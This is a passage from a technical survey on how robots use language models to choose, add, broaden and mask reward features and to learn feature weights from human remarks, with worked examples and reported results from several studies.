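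GPT-4's mistakes were less predictable. Given a command for a warm colour, it accepted dark red and green stripes but rejected red and green stripes. Given a command for a vowel with multiple colours, it accepted plain yellow. Such inconsistencies are unsurprising when each candidate is a separate question, because nothing forces the answers to agree. Newer models may well make fewer of them.

LGA asks GPT-4 whether *the target object* could be of a certain type, and the wording of this question would be a limitation even with a better model. For a robot that carries coffee, the target is the cup, so the correct answer for "laptop" is no, and LGA would remove the laptop from the image even if the robot should avoid it. The sweeping tasks involved objects to avoid, but the commands named them, as in "Sweep the block without touching the pan". The experiments show that GPT-4 can expand a description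 such as "fruit" into the objects it covers. But no scenario included an obstacle that the command didn't mention, so they don't test whether GPT-4 can identify a concern that the user left out.

Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that LGA assumes every relevant feature is visible in a single image, can be outlined and is easy to put into words. This makes it harder to handle relative position and anything that depends on a whole trajectory, such as the robot's speed.

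### Masks for a reward

Hwang and colleagues applied the same idea to rewards in Masked IRL. Their coffee-carrying robot uses the 19 numbers described in the first section instead of a camera image, so the relevance mask has 19 entries. Twelve of the numbers describe the robot's hand (three for position and nine for rotation), and the other seven give the positions of the person and the laptop and the height of the table.

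The researchers give the instruction and an explanation of each number to another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, which reasons through all 19 numbers and then outputs the mask. Their prompt includes some physical knowledge. They tell the model to use horizontal distance for bulky objects such as a person, and they explain how the rotation numbers relate to the direction the cup points. One of those nine rotation numbers is enough to show whether the cup is upright, but a model would have trouble identifying which one without being told how the robot's hand was set up.

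These masks select raw measurements rather than finished features. A mask that keeps the positions of the hand and the laptop lets the reward depend on the distance between them, but the learner still has to discover that distance matters and whether the person wants it larger or smaller. "Stay close to the laptop" and "Stay away from the laptop" should therefore produce the same mask.

The learner gets the rest from demonstrations and the instruction. A single neural network receives both the instruction and the state, as in Fu and colleagues' 2019 method, and Hwang and colleagues train it with maximum-entropy IRL. They mainly compare it with the same network without masks, which they call language-conditioned reward learning (LC-RL).

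### Hard masks and the masking loss

The obvious way to apply a mask is to set every irrelevant number to zero before the network sees it. This is hard masking. Hwang and colleagues prefer a softer method that leaves the state intact but penalises the network during training if its reward depends on the irrelevant numbers. They call this penalty the masking loss. For one demonstration, it is:

L_mask = sum over states s and components j of (1 − m_j) × |r(s^(j)) − r(s)|

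Here m_j is the mask's value for component *j*, and s^(j) is the state *s* with random noise added to that component alone. The noise is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If the component is relevant, 1 − m_j is zero and there is no penalty. If it is irrelevant, the penalty is the amount by which the noise changes the reward. The training objective combines the average of this penalty over the demonstrations with the usual measure of how badly the reward fits them:

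J = L_IRL + λ × L_mask

The number λ (lambda) sets how much the masks count. Hwang and colleagues used 10 in simulation and 1 on the real robot.

Suppose a state has only two components, the distance to the laptop (s₁) and the distance to a person (s₂). The instruction is "Stay away from the laptop", so the mask keeps s₁ and drops s₂. Partway through training, the learned reward is:

r = 0.8·s₁ + 0.3·s₂

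Adding noise of 0.5 to s₂ changes the reward by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the penalty is 0.15. Adding the same noise to s₁ would change the reward by 0.4, but this adds no penalty because s₁ is relevant. The learner can lower its penalty only by reducing the 0.3 weight on s₂. If the person's position did not affect the demonstrations, reducing this weight doesn't worsen the fit, and training pushes it to zero.

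The noise averages 0.5, so for a linear reward the average penalty on a masked component is half the absolute value of its weight. This kind of penalty is called the lasso. It tends to set weights that the data support only weakly to zero and to shrink the others.

### What happens when the mask is wrong

Now suppose the owner does mind how close the hot coffee comes to a person, and the true weight on distance from the person is 0.3. The instruction didn't mention people, so the mask is wrong. The robot must choose between two routes. Route A stays 0.50 from the laptop but passes within 0.10 of the person. Route B stays 0.45 from the laptop and 0.60 from the person. By the owner's true reward, A scores 0.40 + 0.03 = 0.43 and B scores 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.54, so B is better.

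With a hard mask, the robot scores A at 0.40 and B at 0.36, so it wrongly picks A. As with any missing feature, more demonstrations cannot correct this. With the masking loss, the weight might shrink from 0.3 to 0.1 instead of to zero. A then scores 0.41 and B scores 0.42, so the robot still correctly picks B, but by only 0.01.

The number of demonstrations needed to overrule the mask depends on λ, the weight on the penalty. In Hwang and colleagues' objective, the fit is a sum over demonstrations while the penalty is an average, so contradictory evidence builds up and the penalty doesn't. Suppose the weight on s₂ is zero, and at each step the demonstrators stay 0.2 further from the person than the learner predicts. Each demonstration then pushes the weight up with a force of 0.2 per step, and the penalty pushes back with a force of λ/2. With λ at 1, three demonstrations are enough to move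 the weight off zero. With λ at 10, it takes 26. The real reward is a neural network and won't follow these numbers exactly, but a large enough λ makes a soft mask almost as rigid as a hard one.

Under either method, keeping an irrelevant component is again the less serious mistake, because the learner is no worse off than it would be without a mask.

### Results with clear instructions

For the simulated tests, Hwang and colleagues created artificial users who could care about five features: the cup's orientation and its distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. Each feature had a weight of 1, −1 or 0, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations, or 242 without the user who cares about nothing. They trained the network on 40 of these preferences and then, after a short round of further training, tested it on 30 new ones. Its score was the share of trajectory pairs in which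 it preferred the same trajectory as the user.

Masked IRL did at least as well as LC-RL throughout. According to the results section, LC-RL needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to reach a comparable score. The abstract gives 4.7 as a maximum, so the typical saving may be smaller. Hard masking needed up to 33% more demonstrations than Masked IRL.

When the researchers supplied correct masks, hard masking and the masking loss both beat LC-RL, so setting numbers to zero did no harm in itself. With GPT-4o's masks, the masking loss still beat LC-RL, but hard masking performed poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. Hwang and colleagues think this is probably because the hard masks removed relevant numbers. This fits the example above, where a hard mask prevents the learner from using information in the extra demonstrations. However, in a separate check on single-feature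 instructions, masks from clearly worded instructions missed nothing relevant. If this explanation is right, the damage must therefore have come from instructions that combined several features.

For the test on a real robot arm, two experts guided the arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. The researchers then used each learned reward to pick the best of a set of recorded trajectories and measured the regret, which is how much less true reward the chosen trajectory earned than the best one in the set. Masked IRL's average regret was 44.8% lower than LC-RL's when it used GPT-4o's masks and 59.4% lower when it used correct masks, so GPT-4o's masks gave about three quarters of the improvement that correct masks did. Masked IRL's reward also changed much less when the researchers added noise to irrelevant parts of the state, but this is weaker evidence because its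 training penalised almost exactly that kind of change.

These are good results for instructions that state the whole preference. The researchers assigned the preferences that the experts demonstrated, and counted a mask as correct if it matched the assigned preference. Nobody in this part of the study cared about something they hadn't mentioned, although the researchers separately tested vague instructions such as "Stay away".

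Masked IRL could do worse than a method with no mask if the instruction omits a feature that matters. If the owner says only "Stay away from the laptop" but also steers carefully around people, LC-RL can learn the second preference from the demonstrations. Masked IRL saves data by assuming that whatever the instruction doesn't call for has no effect on the reward, so it treats the person's position as irrelevant and penalises the network for learning from it.

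### Obstacles outside the mask

*RoboMP-DINOv2* (Qi and Yang, 2026) gives more direct evidence of what happens when a mask leaves out something important. Qi and Yang worked independently of the two groups above and studied camera images and imitation instead of rewards. In one version of a simulated task, a robot has to put a can in a target location while an obstacle blocks the direct path. The masks cover the can and the target but not the obstacle. Qi and Yang chose which objects to mask themselves, so the experiment tests how a robot should use a mask, not how well a language model can make one.

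All the methods learned from 100 demonstrations per task in tidy scenes. The tests used new object positions, with or without extra clutter. Success rates were as follows:

| How the robot used the mask | Tidy, no obstacle | Tidy, obstacle | Cluttered, no obstacle | Cluttered, obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mask on 3D points | 84% | 7% | 26% | 3% |
| No mask | 82% | 75% | 59% | 52% |
| Mask as an extra image channel | 82% | 77% | 60% | 3% |
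| Mask as a marker on the full image (RoboMP-DINOv2) | 86% | 83% | 83% | 80% |

With a hard mask, the robot could not see the obstacle, and its success rate in tidy scenes fell from 84% to 7%. The other three methods lost only a few percentage points there. Hard masking was still the best method for placing a cube in a tidy scene, at 85% compared with 54% for RoboMP-DINOv2, because nothing outside the mask mattered in that task.

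The third row shows a weakness of soft masks. That robot received the full image and the mask side by side, so the obstacle was always visible, but it succeeded only 3% of the time when the scene also contained clutter. Leaving information in the input doesn't guarantee that a policy will use it properly in a scene unlike its training scenes. RoboMP-DINOv2 instead converts the image into a grid of features, adds a learned marker to the grid squares that the mask covers, and lets the network relate every square to every other.

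### Removing distractors instead

A filter can also start from the objects to remove. *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (Song, Kodagoda and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to extract the objects named in an instruction, such as the spoon and the towel in "put spoon on towel". The filter protects these objects and the robot's arm, then looks for likely distractors, such as forks and spatulas, and paints realistic background over them. An obstacle that is neither protected nor listed as a distractor stays in the picture, so leaving something out of the instruction does less damage than in LGA.

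With 18 lookalike objects around the spoon, the filter raised the success rate of π₀, a robot model pretrained on many tasks, from 43.0% to 77.5%. When Song and colleagues filled the gaps with a flat average colour instead of realistic background, the success rate was only 56.5%. Hard masking of images may therefore do harm partly by making them look strange, not just by removing information.

The filter did worse than no filter on another task, putting a carrot on a plate. Song and colleagues suggest that the other objects helped the model orient itself, partly because it had learned from pictures of cluttered scenes. A person asked to list what mattered for the instruction would have left those objects out, but a trained model can rely on things the task doesn't require.

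Masks also don't specify what to do with the objects they keep. *PEEK* (2025), which has a vision-language model mark the relevant parts of an image, found that masks alone could not handle differences in meaning. In a cube-stacking task, a robot often ignored which cube was supposed to go on top. A mask can't show the order, since the same two cubes are relevant either way. *PEEK* therefore also has the model draw the path the robot's hand should follow.

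*TransMASK* (2026) uses no instruction and instead learns from demonstrations which parts of the state to keep. It aims to keep only what the policy needs to match the person's actions. Someone who always steers round the laptop would then show that the laptop matters without having to say so. However, a small set of demonstrations may also contain spurious correlations.

### Masks with degrees of confidence

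A mask of ones and zeros can't represent uncertainty. GPT-4o's confidence that an object is irrelevant may be close to total for a fruit bowl and much lower for a person standing nearby, but both get a zero. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaces the zeros with graded values. Bobu also worked on Masked IRL, so the paper extends that work rather than testing it independently.

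Their robot has a linear reward and a list of candidate features. A language model reads the task description and estimates how likely each feature is to be irrelevant. The robot then starts from the assumption that the feature's weight *w* is probably close to zero, and subtracts the following amount from the log-probability of any other value:

½ × λ × w²

Each feature has its own λ, which is larger the more likely the feature is to be irrelevant. If λ is 100, the penalty for a weight of 0.3 is 4.5, which takes a lot of evidence to overcome. If λ is 2, the penalty for the same weight is only 0.09, and a few clear choices by the user can establish the weight.

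Merker and colleagues tested this in simulation, with scenes that contained four relevant features and four distractors. In one scene, the robot carried coffee near a laptop and a person, with an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker pen on the table. The robot started from 10 demonstrations in which the simulated user ignored one or two of the relevant features, and then asked the user to choose between pairs of trajectories. Pulling the weights of the irrelevant features towards zero helped the robot recover the true reward faster than a standard method. It improved further when it also discarded what it had inferred from the demonstrations about the ignored features. Much of the error came from relevant features that the user had taught badly.

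The researchers supplied all eight candidates in each scene. If the owner had been worried about a phone that wasn't on the list, the language model could not have marked it as relevant, no matter how strongly it associated coffee with damage to phones.

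## Adding, broadening and removing features

Picking features from a list doesn't help when the list lacks the one that matters, but a language model can write a short piece of code to compute the missing feature. The robot first needs evidence that a feature is missing, such as a demonstration that the current reward can't explain or a complaint from its owner.

### ALGAE

ALGAE (Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations) relies on demonstrations. Peng and colleagues give the robot a few demonstrations and a feature set with something missing. The robot then goes through four steps:

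1. It fits weights to its current features with maximum-entropy IRL and plans the best trajectory under that reward.
2. GPT-4o receives the planned trajectory, the person's demonstration, a description of the task and scene, and the names of the existing features. It must name one new feature that explains what the demonstration did better.
3. GPT-4o writes code that computes this feature from the raw state, and the robot adds it to the set.
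4. IRL refits the weights and the robot plans again. If the new trajectory is close enough to the demonstration, the process ends. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

Planning can reveal that a feature is missing, because the robot's planned path then differs from the one its owner demonstrated. Suppose the coffee robot's only feature is length and the owner demonstrated path B, a moderate detour. A linear reward on length ranks either the shortest or the longest route first, so the robot never plans B. This is true even if the robot has wrongly learned that the owner likes long routes, which would fully explain the choice of B over A. If the robot plans the direct path, GPT-4o compares that path, which goes over the laptop, with the owner's path around it. The owner's path may also have stayed further from a wooden bowl, but GPT-4o has learned from its training text that coffee ruins laptops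 and doesn't hurt bowls, so it can identify the laptop as the missing feature without the owner mentioning it.

Peng and colleagues tested ALGAE on three small grid worlds and on a simulated arm carrying coffee. They compared it with two simpler uses of GPT-4o, neither of which compared trajectories. In one, the model proposed all the features at once from a description of the task and scene. In the other, it also chose the weights. The table gives the arm's scores after the researchers moved the goal, on the same 0-to-1 scale as before.

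| Hidden preference | ALGAE | Model proposes features | Model proposes features and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Stay close to the table | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Keep the cup upright | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Keep away from the person | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

In the grid worlds, ALGAE scored at least 0.99, while the simpler methods scored between 0.72 and 0.86. Another method outscored ALGAE only on the task of keeping away from the person, by 0.01, which is far smaller than ALGAE's standard error of 0.12. When the researchers moved the person instead of the goal, ALGAE and the model that set its own weights both scored 0.53.

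Without a demonstration to explain, GPT-4o tended to propose too many features, and Peng and colleagues found many irrelevant ones in its rewards. In a test with a real Spot robot in a cluttered room, the model that also chose the weights included the robot's position relative to every object in the scene, and ALGAE's lead was larger than in simulation. A demonstration helps the language model work out which of the possible features mattered to the person who gave it.

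The experiments made this easier than it would be in a home. The prompt for the robot arm listed only a person, a laptop and the height of the table. It also included the facts that the cup was fragile and might slip, and a suggestion to consider the robot's orientation. All four hidden preferences were therefore more or less in the prompt, and GPT-4o had to pick the right one.

The researchers also used the true features, those that determined the reward, to decide when to stop. In step 4, they measured how far the robot's trajectory was from the demonstration on those features. A robot that doesn't know them can't do this. If it compared the trajectories only on the features it already had, it might find a match and stop before discovering the laptop. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person could judge the robot's behaviour instead.

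ALGAE can find several missing features one after another. When a task was missing two features, such as distance to the laptop and the cup's orientation, its score rose with each round. But ALGAE only adds features, so wrong guesses and features that are too narrow stay in the set.

### "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!"

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* presents FLEX (Flexible Feature Editing Pipeline), which can add, generalise and mask features. Each type of edit addresses one of the three faults described in the first section. The owner watches the robot and types a correction, GPT-4o edits the features, and IRL fits their weights to demonstrations. For example, the owner might type "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" when the robot is tracking its distance to a bowl.

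**ADD** comes first. GPT-4o decides whether the existing features already account for the correction. Distance to the bowl doesn't, so the model proposes a feature for the laptop, and a second request produces the code. The example code in the prompt computes:

f = (1/n) × sum over matching objects and moments of max(0, 0.4 − d)

Here *d* is the horizontal distance between the robot's hand and an object, and *n* is the number of matching objects. The feature is zero when the hand is more than 0.4 away and grows as the hand gets closer, so a negative weight keeps the cup away from the laptop.

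**GENERALIZE** then asks GPT-4o for the intent behind the correction, which here might be to protect electronics from liquid. The model uses this intent to decide whether to broaden each feature. Every object in the simulation has a list of labels. The laptop's include "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic", and the phone's include "lightweight", "metal" and "electronic". If the model chooses "electronic", the new code finds every object with that label. "Metal" would cover the same two objects, so a demonstration with only these on the table couldn't show which label is right, but the intent behind the correction can.

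**MASK** checks whether the robot needs each feature. The bowl gets a zero, which removes it and leaves distance to electronics. MASK comes last so that it applies to the features in their final form, while ADD comes first so that the other two edits can also apply to the new feature.

MASK could reintroduce the problem of omissions. Its prompt includes the example "go to a book", for which the model should keep only features about the book. If GPT-4o applied this rule literally to the coffee robot, it could remove route length, which the owner cares about but never mentioned. The model also receives the original instruction and all previous corrections, so it will probably keep features that reflect concerns the owner has typed, but these inputs don't protect a sensible feature that came from a designer.

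### FLEX compared with simpler editors

The first experiments used two grid worlds, a kitchen and a landscape with lava. In the kitchen, the simulated user wanted the robot to avoid hot appliances (a stove and a kettle) and didn't care about the fridge. The correction was always "Don't burn yourself on the stove." The researchers varied the starting features so that each of seven scenarios needed a different combination of edits. In the hardest, the robot's starting features were its distances to the goal and the fridge, so it had to add distance to the stove, broaden that feature to cover all heat sources and remove distance to the fridge.

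There were three competitors. ALGAE, which now also received the correction, could only add features. Mask-From-Exhaustive (MFE) started with a long list and removed whatever seemed irrelevant. The unscaffolded method (USF) asked GPT-4o for a complete new list in one go. These were the average scores:

| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE | MFE | USF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
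| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalise | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalise | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

FLEX was bound to do well in scenarios built around its own three edits. The comparison with USF is more informative, because USF used the same language model and could make any edit. USF scored 0.99 on one of the harder combinations but only 0.64 when it just had to add the stove. Splitting the task into three narrow questions made GPT-4o much more consistent.

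ALGAE lost only 0.05 in the scenario where it should have removed the fridge, which fits the earlier argument that an irrelevant feature is the less serious fault. It is harder to explain why ALGAE and MFE scored low when a scenario needed both adding and masking, since they did well when it needed only one of these.

The researchers also tested each edit separately, running it 105 times. ADD made the wrong edit in 8.6% of trials, GENERALIZE in 5.7% and MASK in 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would lead to at least one mistake. FLEX's scores are higher than expected at that error rate, so either many mistakes did little harm or the five random seeds behind each score happened to be favorable.

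In the four scenarios that needed broadening, the kitchen robot also had to avoid a kettle that the correction didn't mention. FLEX could infer this because a kettle is dangerous for the same reason as a stove. GENERALIZE would have no basis for inferring an unmentioned concern of a different kind, such as not blocking the kitchen door.

### A series of corrections

People rarely give just one correction, so the next experiments used series of five, with the objects changing in between. In the coffee task, the series went as follows:

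1. Only a bowl is on the table, and the user mistakenly says "Go near the bowl." The robot adds a feature for the bowl.
2. A laptop appears, and the user asks the robot not to spill on it. The robot adds a feature for the laptop.
3. The bowl now overlaps with the laptop, so the two features pull in opposite directions. The user tells the robot to ignore the bowl, and it removes that feature.
4. A phone overlaps with the laptop. The robot avoids both, and the user is satisfied.
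5. The laptop is gone, and the robot carries the coffee over the phone. The user complains, and the robot broadens "laptop" to "electronics".

The fourth stage shows how a missing feature can go unnoticed even when a user supervises the robot. The robot had no feature for phones, but avoiding the laptop also took it away from the phone, so its path looked right to the user until the laptop was gone.

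The researchers ran similar series for a candle near flammable objects and a bowling ball near fragile ones. FLEX learned the true reward after one or two corrections and kept scoring well on both earlier and later stages. It had presumably broadened "laptop" before anyone mentioned a phone, since it did well on the phone stage that early. The other methods needed more corrections and got worse as corrections accumulated, partly because they added irrelevant features.

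Twelve people then typed their own corrections in a simulator. Each used FLEX, ALGAE and MFE on different tasks, giving five corrections per method. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE on task performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended changes. Between FLEX and MFE, only the difference in understanding intent was significant (p = 0.031). The researchers also combined the participants' corrections with expert demonstrations on a real robot arm, and FLEX recovered the intended reward by the end of the series.

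These corrections came from real people, but the researchers chose the preferences in advance and showed each participant the robot's trajectory next to the ideal one. The study therefore tests whether FLEX can handle ordinary people's wording. It provides much less evidence about what people would forget to mention, because participants could see on the screen what was wrong.

### How broad is too broad?

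Broadening "laptop" to "electronics" protects the phone, but it also covers the coffee machine, and the robot has to put the cup under that. The label is also too narrow, because it leaves out a stack of paper, which coffee can ruin. The owner probably wants to protect any object that liquid damages, but FLEX can only generalise to labels that someone has given the objects.

Demonstrations can't easily correct this. All electronics share one weight, so if the owner demonstrates taking the cup to the coffee machine, IRL makes the weight less negative and the robot becomes less careful around the laptop. FLEX has no edit that narrows a feature. The owner would have to get FLEX to add a separate feature for the coffee machine, with a weight that cancels the broad feature's effect there.

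Averaging over devices in the example code causes another problem. Suppose the cup spends five moments at a distance of 0.1 from the laptop. If the laptop is the only electronic device, the feature is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. If there are four other devices at the far end of the table, it falls to 0.3. With the same weight, the penalty for the near miss is a fifth as large, although the laptop is in just as much danger. Summing over the devices, or using the distance to the nearest one, would avoid this.

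How broad a feature should be depends on the purpose of the task. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush. The person could be packing art supplies, in which case the robot should also pack modelling clay, or setting aside painting supplies, in which case it should leave the clay behind.

GIFT keeps the robot's features and weights fixed. A language model compares the person's demonstrations with other trajectories, such as the shortest path, and infers the person's purpose. In a new scene, the model identifies the objects relevant to that purpose, and the robot treats each one like the matching object from training. For example, the robot could apply a reward learned with a laptop to a phone.

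Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects. It predicted the preferred trajectory more often than methods that matched objects by name or appearance. Matching by name can confuse a paintbrush with a toothbrush, and matching by appearance can confuse a paintbrush with a broomstick. GIFT beat the next best method by 20% on the two tasks where the researchers tried more than one purpose, and by 7% on the other two. When the same language model matched objects without first inferring a purpose, it missed many relevant ones.

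Amin and colleagues checked the inferred purposes by measuring how similar the sentences were to the true ones. This is a weak test of breadth, because "avoid laptops" and "avoid electronics" are similar sentences but only the second applies to a phone. The researchers acknowledge that language models may vary unpredictably in how broadly they state a purpose, and that GIFT has no way to abstain when the purpose is uncertain.

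### Rewards written whole

ALGAE and FLEX use IRL to learn the weights. In other systems, a language model produces both the features and the weights, so no demonstrations are needed.

In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023) wrote a set of reward terms by hand, each measuring how far the robot was from a target, such as a desired body height. GPT-4 chose only the targets and weights. The system reliably handled 90% of 17 simulated tasks, compared with 50% for a method that combined ready-made skills.

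GPT-4 could still leave out a necessary term. When it wrote the reward for "Open the drawer" directly, it often rewarded an open drawer but not moving the hand towards the handle. Yu and colleagues got better results by first having the model describe the motion in words, using a template. The missing term in the drawer example is easy to notice because the drawer stays shut. An omission is harder to notice when the task still succeeds, as when a reward for "bring me a coffee" omits the laptop but the coffee still arrives.

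*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) dropped the fixed terms. GPT-4 received a goal and a description of the environment as Python classes, and wrote the whole reward function as code. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, robots trained on this code learned about as well as robots trained on experts' rewards, or better. For door opening, the paper reports that leaving out the door's change in position hindered learning, while leaving out the final stage of steadying the door made the task easier to learn. An owner might well have wanted that final stage, even though leaving it out improved the results.

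Users can watch a video of the trained robot and ask for changes. For example, the instruction "lie down" doesn't specify which way up a four-legged robot should be. After a user explained that the robot's top should face the other way, GPT-4 rewrote the reward and the robot learned the right position.

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automates much of this revision. It gives GPT-4 the environment's source code and has it write 16 reward functions at a time. It then trains a robot on each, scores the results with a measure of success supplied with the task, and asks GPT-4 to improve the best one. With five separate runs of five rounds each, it tried up to 400 reward functions per task. The resulting rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks. Later systems that evolve rewards include *Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (2025).

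Such a search can correct an omission only if the omission lowers the score. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic feedback with a person's comments while teaching a simulated humanoid to run. The humanoid ran slightly slower, but with a safer and more stable gait. A large majority of 20 people preferred it to the version trained on the best automatically selected reward, so the original score did not measure something these people cared about.

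### What is lost when features and weights arrive together

A robot that chooses features and fits weights in separate steps can tell a wrong weight from a missing feature. If it passes too close to the laptop, it can refit the weights first, and if no weights explain the demonstrations, it needs a new feature. Having a model write the whole reward offers no such check, and rewriting the program may also change parts that worked. USF scored 0.64 when it only had to add a stove, which suggests that rewriting can damage working parts, although USF rewrote only the features.

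The weights also stop reflecting the particular person. Two owners who say "bring me a coffee" get the same trade-off between speed and safety, even if one has a cheap old laptop and the other's laptop holds an unfinished thesis. They can ask in words for a different trade-off, but their demonstrations no longer set the weights.

The ALGAE experiments show that separating features from weights isn't enough by itself. When features were proposed from the task description alone, weights chosen by GPT-4o did about as well on the arm tasks as weights learned from demonstrations. Learned weights helped only with a better set of features. Consistent with this, Ma and colleagues suggest that people supply the variables and a language model writes the reward. They found that Eureka could greatly improve even poor human-written rewards, and hypothesise that people generally know which variables matter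 but are worse at turning them into a reward.

Whole programs are also harder to check. Ma and colleagues print an example for a robot hand that rotates an object. Its reward is 0.5 times a rotation term, plus 0.3 times a distance term, minus 0.2 times an "angular velocity penalty". The penalty is zero up to a speed of 0.5, and above that it is:

exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5))

At a speed of 0.6 this gives 0.61, but at 1.5 it gives only 0.007, so the penalty almost disappears when the object spins fast. Someone who read only the terms' names would think the reward discouraged high speeds. The program reports each term separately, so IRL could in principle refit the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 from demonstrations. But no weight on the last term would turn it into a penalty that grows with speed.

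## Turning comments and corrections into feature weights

A robot with the right features still has to learn their weights. FLEX learns them from demonstrations, but a robot can also use people's comments on its behavior. It can learn about a weight from "Too close!" if it can work out which feature the person means, whether they want more or less of it, and by how much.

### A remark as a measurement

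Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, treat each remark as a rough measurement of the speaker's weights. Software extracts two things from the remark. One is a list of numbers, **f**, showing which features the remark concerns. The other is a sentiment score, ζ (zeta), which is positive for praise and negative for criticism. The learner then assumes:

ζ = f·w + noise

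Here *w* is the list of the person's true weights, and the noise follows a bell curve centered on zero. For the comment "I think Yellow is bad", **f** has a 1 for yellow and zeros elsewhere, and the score was −16. The learner therefore treats −16 as a noisy measurement of the weight on yellow.

Suppose the learner starts with a guess of 0 for a weight, with a variance of 1, and hears a remark worth −1 with a noise variance of 0.5. Each piece of information counts in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The guess has a precision of 1 and the remark has a precision of 2. The new precision is their sum, 3, so the new variance is 1/3, or 0.33. The new estimate is the precision-weighted average:

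(1 × 0 + 2 × (−1)) / 3 = −0.67

If the person repeats the remark, the estimate moves to −0.80 and the variance falls to 0.20. The second remark has less effect because the first already reduced the variance.

Sumers and colleagues used a starting variance of 25 with the same noise variance of 0.5, so the remark about yellow moves the weight from 0 to about −15.7 in one step. Learning is fast, but a remark that the software misinterprets changes the weights just as much.

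The software fills in **f** according to the type of remark. A descriptive remark names the features itself. An imperative remark, such as "Top left would have been better", refers to what the robot should have done, so **f** counts the features of the objects in the top left. An evaluative remark, such as "Good job", refers to what the robot just did, so **f** counts the features of that behaviour. The entries of **f** always add up to 1.

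"Good job" doesn't reveal which feature earned the praise. Suppose the coffee robot carries the cup high and clear of the laptop, and **f** gives each feature 0.5. With the same starting guesses and noise as before, praise worth +1 raises both weights to 0.5, even if the owner cares only about the laptop. If the owner then says "I don't like the cup that high" (−1), the weight on height falls to −0.4 and the weight on avoiding the laptop rises to 0.8. The laptop weight rises even though the second remark doesn't mention the laptop, because if height didn't earn the praise, avoiding the laptop probably did. A later, more specific remark can therefore correct a wrong guess about what earned the praise.

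### Teaching with free-form remarks

To see how people teach when nobody restricts what they say, Sumers and colleagues had 104 pairs of online workers play a game as learner and teacher. In each of ten rounds, the learner steered a robot for eight seconds to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points each, and the teacher then sent chat messages. Only the teacher could see what the shapes were worth. Teachers praised or criticised in 63% of rounds, described features in 34% and pointed to a better action in only 6%. They tended to describe features early and switch to praise as the learner improved.

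Another 148 people then each taught one of three programs. The "literal" program worked as described above. The "pragmatic" program added two assumptions about what people leave out. It treated a remark with neutral sentiment, such as "pink circles", as mild praise, and it followed each remark with a strongly negative reading (−30) for the features the remark didn't mention. The third program was a small neural network trained on the human pairs' games to predict the weights directly.

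The pragmatic program earned 42.8% of the highest possible score on average, compared with 34.7% for the literal program and 35.0% for the network. Human learners earned 44.3%, although they had the advantage of seeing their scores during the game.

The assumption about unmentioned features probably suits a game in which naming the best shape tells the learner most of what it needs, but it would be dangerous in a kitchen. If the owner says "Nice and quick" without mentioning the laptop, the program would infer that the owner dislikes keeping coffee away from it. The assumption can therefore reverse an unmentioned concern, rather than just remove it as a relevance mask can.

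The other assumption has a similar problem. "The cup was right over the laptop" contains no obviously negative word, so sentiment software could well score it as neutral, and the pragmatic program would then treat it as praise. The neural network had trouble with negative descriptions too, because its training data contained few of them.

### Why the person said "the JetBlue flight"

A request for a single task can also reveal feature weights. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) give the example of someone who asks a booking program for "the JetBlue flight", which is also expensive. The person might want that flight because they like JetBlue or because they like expensive flights. But they could have asked for "the expensive flight" instead, so their wording suggests that the airline matters more to them.

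Their model assumes that people choose words partly to get the right flight now and partly to describe what they like in general:

P(u | w) = α × P_action(u | w) + (1 − α) × P_reward(u | w)

Here *u* is what the person says and *w* is their weights. P_action is the probability that they would say *u* to pick out the best flight on offer, and P_reward is the probability that they would say it to describe their weights. Lin and colleagues set α (alpha) to 0.5, which gives the two purposes equal importance.

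Suppose the learner thinks it equally likely that the person likes JetBlue or likes expensive flights. Either phrase would pick out the flight, so P_action is 0.5 in both cases. Someone describing their taste would say "JetBlue" 90% of the time if they liked JetBlue and 10% if they liked expensive flights. The full probability of "the JetBlue flight" is then 0.70 if the person likes JetBlue and 0.30 if they like expensive flights, so the learner becomes 70% confident that the person likes JetBlue. A learner that considered only the chosen flight would stay at 50%, and one that took the words purely as a description of taste would reach 90%.

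Lin and colleagues tested this with a game in which one player was given weights on eight features, such as airline, price and number of stops. In each of several rounds, the player described the best of three new flights to a partner. The researchers collected 2,568 messages and tested their model on the 91 games in which the players had communicated best. They measured how often the inferred weights picked the right flight from three new ones, which guessing would do a third of the time. The full model was right 59.1% of the time, compared with 57.8% using only the descriptions and 52.8% using only the chosen flights. Knowing three randomly chosen weights perfectly and nothing about the other five gives 60.2%.

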